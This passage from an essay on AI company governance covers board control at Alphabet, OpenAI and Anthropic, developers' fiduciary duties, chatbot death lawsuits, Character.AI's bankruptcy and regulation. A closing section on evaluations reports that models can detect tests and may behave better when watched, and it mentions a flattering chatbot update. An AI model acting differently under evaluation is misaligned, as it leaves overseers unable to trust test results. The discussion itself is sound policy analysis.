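Lévesque calls Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, a "traditional for-profit corporation". Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each. These give them just over half of all votes, although they own a far smaller part of the company.

Because Alphabet's founders control the company, its other shareholders can't replace the board against their wishes, whether those shareholders want more profit or more caution. If Page and Brin wanted Google to give up a lucrative but harmful product, they could almost certainly arrange it under the business judgment rule, but they have no duty to do so.

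According to a 2021 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would keep powerful AI out of the control of a single company, until Google ended the talks. As a subsidiary, DeepMind couldn't adopt the structure without its parent's approval.

### OpenAI and the board crisis of 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its launch announcement, quoted in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025), promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm with a cap on returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Investors who had reached the cap would gain nothing more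 if the company crossed an ethical line to increase its profits.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the business. Investors had no vote on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within four days. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had removed him were by then on their way out.

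No court or shareholder overruled OpenAI's board after it dismissed Sam Altman, and an independent review later found that the board had acted within its authority. But the directors could not make anyone work for Altman's successor. If the staff had moved to Microsoft together, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A board's formal power has little effect when the staff side with the person it has dismissed and have somewhere else to go.

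It is less certain whether a board could hold a safety limit under the same pressure. The review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, led to the dismissal. The directors also gave staff almost no evidence to justify such a drastic step. A board that published test results showing a model to be dangerous would probably have kept more staff on its side, and few people resign over a two-month product delay. But staff and investors now have much more to lose than in 2023.

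### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI later wanted to restructure to raise money on more ordinary terms. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control, without the earlier cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it, and Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) puts Microsoft's stake at 27%.

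The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and Stokel-Walker describe the main conditions between them:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove any of them.
- The company must put safety ahead of financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
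- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.

The committee's power to halt a release is unusually strong because it covers harms that nobody has written a test for. A committee with this power could have held back the flattering GPT-4o update based on the expert testers' unease.

Its independence is more doubtful. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's as a non-voting observer. The foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so if halting a model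 took $100 billion off OpenAI's value, the foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have spent on charity.

Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since it had never imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman complicates his claim, because the board did use its power. But the board lost, and the dispute was not about safety.

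### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charitable mission to make money. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the court to dismantle the for-profit company.

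After three weeks of testimony in May 2026, a nine-person jury took about two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted its verdict. DW adds that she dismissed the claims and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jury cleared OpenAI without ruling on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The case illustrates how hard it is for an outsider to enforce a mission. OpenAI changed in steps over many years, and someone who waits until the departure is unmistakable may miss the three-year limit for suing. Musk also owns a competitor, xAI, so he had his own reasons for wanting OpenAI broken up. Delaware and California secured much more by negotiating before the restructuring went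 through.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides power between trustees who own none of the company and founders who own roughly a tenth of it. The division runs through five classes of share, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and the company's filing describe:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
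|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A holding company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything, including directors the trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
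| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in October. The four trustees are Neil Shah, who chairs the trust and runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

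The trustees choose four of Anthropic's seven directors but don't vote on launches themselves, so they rely on those directors to prevail in board decisions. Even one vacancy can weaken this arrangement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. For about five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust's majority depended on the vote of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie.

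The founders' share elects the other three directors. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, so the other shareholders would decide. The share ceases to exist after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. A founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep their say. Companies without a mission to protect also use such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

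*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has in effect given its staff a formal share of a similar power. The provision could rescue the company from incompetent trustees, but it could also let people whose wealth is in Anthropic's shares remove a restraint that had become expensive. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks its members are better suited to general governance than to judging AI safety.

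Investors can also exert pressure without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If Google does so, Anthropic will have to meet those targets to get the money, whatever its trustees think of the products that produced the revenue.

### Who could stop a harmful product

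Suppose each company had a product that made a lot of money and did serious harm.

| Company | Who could stop it | Who could remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | The chief executive or the board | The board can remove the chief executive, and Page and Brin can replace the board |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the company's board or the foundation's safety committee | The company's board can remove the chief executive, and the foundation can replace that board and choose the committee |
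| Anthropic | The chief executive or a majority of the board | The board can remove the chief executive; the trust can replace four directors and the founders three |

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has a separate committee with an explicit right to halt a release. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough, so the committee has to oppose him to halt a release. OpenAI's foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose one another, so the attorneys general are the main outside check on them.

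It is less clear who has final authority at Anthropic. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) ("Who really has a say at Anthropic before its stock-market listing") describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust would normally have to act through the directors it elects. It receives advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to the board.

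### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders, and that the company must weigh their returns against its mission. Anthropic may therefore give up profit, and outside shareholders could not vote to stop it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Most investors do not seem to have been very worried, since Anthropic raised a record sum in November.

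Investors may have been reassured by the rest of the filing, which lists among the company's advantages a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic would not need a trust if that were always true. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone.

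Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, which partly explains the imbalance. But Anthropic's directors must balance three interests, two of which belong to people who are not shareholders, and nobody is required to write a comparable document for those people.

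### Does structure change conduct?

Lévesque's study for the AI Now Institute finds that the three companies converge in their conduct, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", even though their legal forms differ and OpenAI has had several. This suggests that structure does not matter a great deal. She attributes the convergence to the cost of AI, which forces each company to keep raising money. She cites a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic in September 2025 and a net margin of −134% for OpenAI in 2024, a loss of $1.34 for every dollar of revenue. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock-market listings to weaken the companies' missions further, although they also give activist shareholders new opportunities.

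The comparison covers only three companies, all under the same financial pressure, so it can't show how a mission-protecting structure would work in a company that had enough money. A few costly exceptions would also be enough to refute a conclusion about *any* tension.

Anthropic provides the best exceptions. It refused the Pentagon's terms after officials had threatened its other business, and it announced a delay in training its next model eleven days after Lévesque's study came out. The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a weaker exception, because customers would also have disliked the model's faults.

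Her more modest claim, that structure alone does not force a company to follow its mission, still holds in these cases. Amodei announced both of Anthropic's decisions, and public benefit corporation law required neither. Google was an ordinary corporation when it gave up Project Maven in 2018 under pressure from its staff. OpenAI's nonprofit still had full control of the business when the company released the flattering update in April 2025.

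A company's structure can still help a chief executive who already wants to keep an ethical limit. Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If investors had elected Anthropic's whole board, they could have replaced him after he defied the Pentagon. They may not have wanted to, but they chose too few directors to do it by themselves.

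The harder case is when a chief executive wants to launch a product and a trust or committee refuses. No such refusal is publicly known at OpenAI or Anthropic. Executives may drop plans when they expect an objection, in which case the structure works out of public view, or nobody may ever have objected. OpenAI's safety committee could help outsiders tell which is true by disclosing, some months later, which releases it changed or delayed. Anthropic's trustees could do the same in their commentary in the annual report.

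## Legal duties, liability and outside checks

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees belong to the organisations they are supposed to restrain, but courts, legislators and outside evaluators are independent of those organisations and can change what a company gains by ignoring an ethical limit. In the example of two companies racing to release a model, releasing early is no longer profitable if an accident would cost the company itself 20 or more, and lawsuits or fines could raise the cost that far. A legal duty to users could go further and forbid some ways of making money before anybody is hurt.

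### When a developer owes its users loyalty

Trustees, doctors and lawyers have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the people they serve before their own. Lange argues that developers of long-term AI assistants owe users the same kind of duty, based on three features of the relationship. The developer controls things that matter to the user's welfare, such as how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. The user can do little about those choices except change the settings or leave. The user also relies on the developer more and more as personal disclosures and months of conversation accumulate.

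Under Lange's test, a developer is a user's fiduciary if it has undertaken to act in the user's interest and the user reasonably relies on that. Power over the user's interests is not enough by itself, since employers have such power over employees without being their fiduciaries. A developer can make the undertaking without a contract, by designing an assistant that expresses concern and invites trust, and a disclaimer in the terms of service does not cancel it. The undertaking is stronger if the product is built for support or sensitive advice, invites people to disclose a lot, or is meant for continuous use. A companion app clearly qualifies. So does a general assistant that someone has customised and used for months, but probably not a tool that a person uses once.

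A developer that passes this test owes four duties:

- **Loyalty:** it must not put its own commercial interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the user's.
- **Care:** it must make informed decisions, which includes finding out whether the product is harming people.
- **Candour:** it must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, and announce important changes in advance.
- **Good faith:** it may change the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship users entered.

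A developer breaches its duty of care if it could detect a slowly developing harm in its own data but does not look for it, even if it could not have prevented the harm. OpenAI seems to have failed in this way when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. It had research on emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its release process.

Whether a company meets its duty of loyalty depends largely on what it trains the model to increase. Signals that track users' benefit create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings track that benefit imperfectly, so Lange treats reliance on them as a question of competence at first. Relying on them becomes disloyal if the developer knows they mislead but keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict from the start. By this standard, OpenAI's thumbs-up signal raised a question of care,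 but its goal of 5% more daily users would raise a question of loyalty if it influenced how ChatGPT talks to people.

A developer that cannot remove such a conflict has to keep it from affecting its decisions. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training and tests, having outsiders review the training, recording the reasons for decisions and naming who is accountable for them. He doubts this will always be enough. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but training can build the engagement target into the assistant's answers. If the developer cannot separate the target from the answers, it has to stop the activity that creates the conflict, which in practice would probably mean not training on retention data.

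Good faith can also limit changes that a company makes for its users' benefit. Suppose a company makes its chatbot disagree with people more often because it believes this is better for them, announces the change and accepts a drop in engagement. Lange thinks the company may still wrong its users, who did not sign up for its idea of their own good, so it should justify the change with special care and offer alternatives where possible. But he also regards flattery as a breach of candour. If users have grown fond of a flattering chatbot, the company therefore has a duty to correct it, but its duty of good faith limits how it can do so.

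### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The idea of applying fiduciary duties to technology companies is older than today's chatbots. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin compared online platforms to doctors and lawyers, who learn intimate things about the people they serve and may not use that knowledge against them. He argued that the law could impose similar duties on platforms without violating their freedom of speech.

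Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that loyalty to users would conflict with that duty every day at a company that earns its money by capturing attention and selling ads. They also thought the proposal would leave the business model unchanged, and that an impressive label could distract lawmakers from stronger measures. Lange adds enforcement at scale to critics' objections.

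The objection about shareholders is fairly weak legally. Directors may not break the law for profit, so a statutory duty to users would take priority, as food-safety rules do. Balkin gave much the same answer. However, the profit motive would remain, and a board that earns money from engagement will look for the weakest version of the duty that a court will accept. Doctors who charge by the operation face a similar temptation, and medicine relies on licensing and malpractice suits as well as their sense of duty.

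The objection about the business model is harder to answer. Lange's version of the duty answers it better than a promise not to misuse data would, because he requires a company to give up an activity whose conflict it cannot neutralise. But he offers his account as a guide to how companies should organise themselves and as a complement to regulation, not as a claim that users can take to court. He also warns that developers could adopt some of his measures, declare themselves compliant and leave the conflict in place.

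Erickson (2026) points out in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to chatbots, so a chatbot could put an advertiser ahead of the user without saying so. Erickson would require it to disclose the conflict or, if the conflict is serious enough, refuse to answer. A service funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when someone asked about a business loan, and Grok could remind people who owns it when they ask about Elon Musk. In the advertising experiments, models often left out this kind of information.

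A duty of loyalty would be most useful where harm is difficult to prove. A trustee who invests the fund's money in a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds, and a court can make her hand over the profit. A court applying the same rule to a chatbot would examine the company's records of what it trained the model to increase, and nobody would have to prove how a conversation affected a particular person's mind. The duty would do little to prevent harm to people other than the user, though, because a perfectly loyal assistant might help its user hurt somebody else.

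### The lawsuits over deaths

Families have meanwhile sued under older law. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself, and his mother, Megan Garcia, took Character.AI to court in 2024. She accused the company's chatbot of drawing him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforcing his suicidal thoughts. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle her case and several others. The claims included negligence, wrongful death, product liability and deceptive trade practices. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings gave no terms and contained no admission of liability. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Character.AI's two co-founders were also among the defendants expected to settle. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October. A settlement can compensate a family, but it gives other companies no ruling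 on what the law requires of them.

OpenAI faces many more cases. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious his conversations were but did not end them, and that the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

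OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It says that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if both claims are true, ChatGPT could still have made his death more likely. A court has to decide causation for one person, and nobody can observe what would have happened to him without ChatGPT.

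Some of the plaintiffs are suing over harm to people other than the user. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a case to proceed alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a man's killing of his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In September, people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The complaints accuse the company's executives of caring more about its image than about public safety, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If such claims succeed, OpenAI will have to pay for some of the harm its products cause to third parties.

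### When damages deter

Damages deter a company if it expects to pay more than it gains. Suppose a new feature would earn $10 million and has a one in ten chance of doing $300 million of harm. The expected harm is $30 million, so the company should not launch the feature. Whether the company reaches the same conclusion depends on what it would end up paying. The figures below assume it can earn 15% a year on money it has not yet paid out.

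| If the harm occurs | Expected payment | Expected gain from launching |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all of it at once | $30 million | −$20 million |
| It pays for all of it, five years later | $14.9 million | −$4.9 million |
| Victims can prove only a fifth of it | $6 million | $4 million |
| They prove a fifth, and it pays five years later | $3 million | $7 million |
| It owes all of it but has only $50 million, counting the feature's earnings | $5 million | $5 million |

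Delay adds to the effect of weak proof, though in this example it would not make the launch worthwhile by itself. Courts can correct for weak proof by awarding more than the harm in the cases that succeed. If victims can prove only a fifth of the harm, awards would have to be five times the harm proved. Larger awards don't help if the company cannot pay them, but compulsory insurance can, since an insurer would charge more for riskier products.

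Litigation has been slow. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The court did not approve the team of lawyers who would lead the cases until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then, almost a year had passed since the Raines sued, and OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

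Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour well before a verdict. Character.AI stopped offering teenagers open-ended chats while families were suing it, and fear of a trial may have prompted some of OpenAI's safeguards. But regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so it is hard to say how much of the change the suits caused.

### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character.AI's accounts suggest that operational problems contributed more to its bankruptcy than legal liability did. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing Adams's court declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7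 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even without legal fees or salaries. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Character.AI's bankruptcy limits what lawsuits can still achieve. The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the judge agrees, the new owner should receive the product largely without the old claims, and people it harmed before the sale will have to seek payment from whatever remains.

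A new company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including the app and the AI models, at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology and other intellectual property. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the sales still need the court's approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Together, the two bids are about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023.

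Users' chats will move with the platform, except for those of under-18s. State attorneys general say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The exception protects only minors whom the company has identified as under 18.

It also may not reach what the models have already learned. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, notes that deleting a conversation does not remove its traces from a model trained on it. The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale, citing earlier orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. In 2022 the FTC made the diet company WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy any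 algorithms built with personal information collected from young children through Kurbo. An order like this can deter even a company with no money, because it takes away what the company gained. In this case it would also destroy much of what the creditors hope to sell, and some of those creditors may be injured families.

### Meta's $17 billion settlement

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, who accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading families about the risks and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Meta denies the allegations. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the amount as up to $17 billion over ten years and describes the settlement as a proposal. The judge approved it within hours of its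 filing, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion, and about $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Even the full amount averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom called the amount "hardly a body blow" in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

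The design rules may cost Meta more, because they limit engagement directly. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also hide like counts from them and let them choose a feed that is not personalised. A company can decide that a profitable feature is worth paying a fine for, but it does not have that choice when it is ordered to switch the feature off.

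The settlement also lowers the daily limit to one hour and lengthens the night block if rivals accept similar terms. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that YouTube and TikTok would together have to pay a matching sum before Meta owed the conditional part. This arrangement resembles the conditional promises that AI companies have made about safety, except that a court can enforce it. Meta publicly urged its rivals to join, although their joining would cost it about $5 billion. It may have wanted good publicity, or it may think that teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram will otherwise switch to TikTok.

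These rules cover social media, not AI chatbots. But in October, eight states sued OpenAI, and many of their accusations echo the claims against Meta, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). States can address harm spread thinly across many people better than a single family can, because they can sue over a company's product design and statements without proving what caused a particular death. States are not much faster than families, though. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on Instagram's effects on teenage girls in 2021, the states sued in 2023, and Meta settled in 2026.

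### Rules on manipulation, companions and advertising

Legislators can ban a practice before anyone has sued over it. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, about OpenAI's current pace, 7% would be $3.5 billion.

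The requirement of significant harm excludes many manipulative practices. A companion app that pleads with a user to stay and gains an extra minute is manipulating that person, but losing a minute is not a significant harm. Even if the app did this every night for a year, a regulator would have to show that the cumulative harm was significant. Promoting a payday loan to someone in serious financial trouble fits the second ban better, because their economic situation makes them vulnerable and the loan can be ruinous.

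California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that the companion is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

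An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This helps when harm is hard to measure, because the user must show an injury but not its full extent. The law does less to limit tactics that keep people using a product. Legislators removed a draft provision restricting unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, and a companion chatbot may still beg a user to stay. The protections for minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which gives a company some reason not to find out. Lange's duty of care would discourage this, because it treats avoidable ignorance as a breach.

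Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors in the United States, was still a proposal in October 2026, according to Ji and colleagues. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. The ban would cost OpenAI little at first, because the company began by showing ads only to adults. It would mainly make that choice harder to reverse when advertising growth slows. The ban would also depend on age-estimation software, which mistakes some minors for adults.

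### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of these rules need someone who can see what a company is doing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Meta's court-approved auditor is a useful comparison.

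| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | Meta's auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company | Court-approved settlement |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each | "Expansive access to information and resources" |
| Reporting | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Regular reports, and a right to take concerns to the attorneys general |

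Under Lange's standard, outside reviewers should have no commercial tie to the developer, see its training data, monitoring and cost figures, and be free to publish what they find. METR comes closest to meeting the access requirement, but neither AI company gives reviewers complete freedom to publish.

A report that METR published on 5 November gives some idea of how the arrangement at Anthropic works. METR used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and it separately said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public shows that its review is clearly more than a formality. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for its main conclusion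 and cannot judge whether the redactions were narrow.

Publication delays could matter as much as redactions. When a company releases a new model every few months, a report delayed by that long describes a product that many customers have stopped using.

An evaluator with METR's access could also investigate ordinary commercial conflicts. It could do things outsiders can't do by talking to the chatbot, such as read the list of reward signals and their weights, check whether retention data had influenced them, and look at A/B tests in which a more honest version lost to a more popular one.

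### When the evaluation becomes the target

An evaluation is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on a count of more than 100 suggestions to seek help, and California will soon collect similar counts from every companion service. A company can raise such a count by having its chatbot give a helpline number whenever someone sounds sad, even if people learn to skip the message. At Meta's trial, the states accused the head of Instagram of promoting "Take a Break" as a protection although very few teenagers used it. A count of Instagram's safety features would still have included it.

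In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly only during them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading AI models could also tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance. A model may therefore behave well in an evaluation and differently with customers, even if nobody at the company intended it.

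Tuning a model just to pass is harder with embedded evaluators than with a fixed set of tests. Embedded evaluators can change the questions without notice, sample real conversations where privacy rules allow, and examine how the company trained a model that suddenly passes. If Anthropic's staff had tuned a model to do well on METR's tests, someone with access to the training records would have a fair chance of noticing.

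Evaluators also risk losing access, since METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. Even bank examiners, who have a legal right of entry, can become too close to the banks they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its bank supervision, and his 2009 report found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Regulators try to prevent this by moving examiners to a different bank every few years. METR could rotate its staff too, but only a law could stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a report it disliked.
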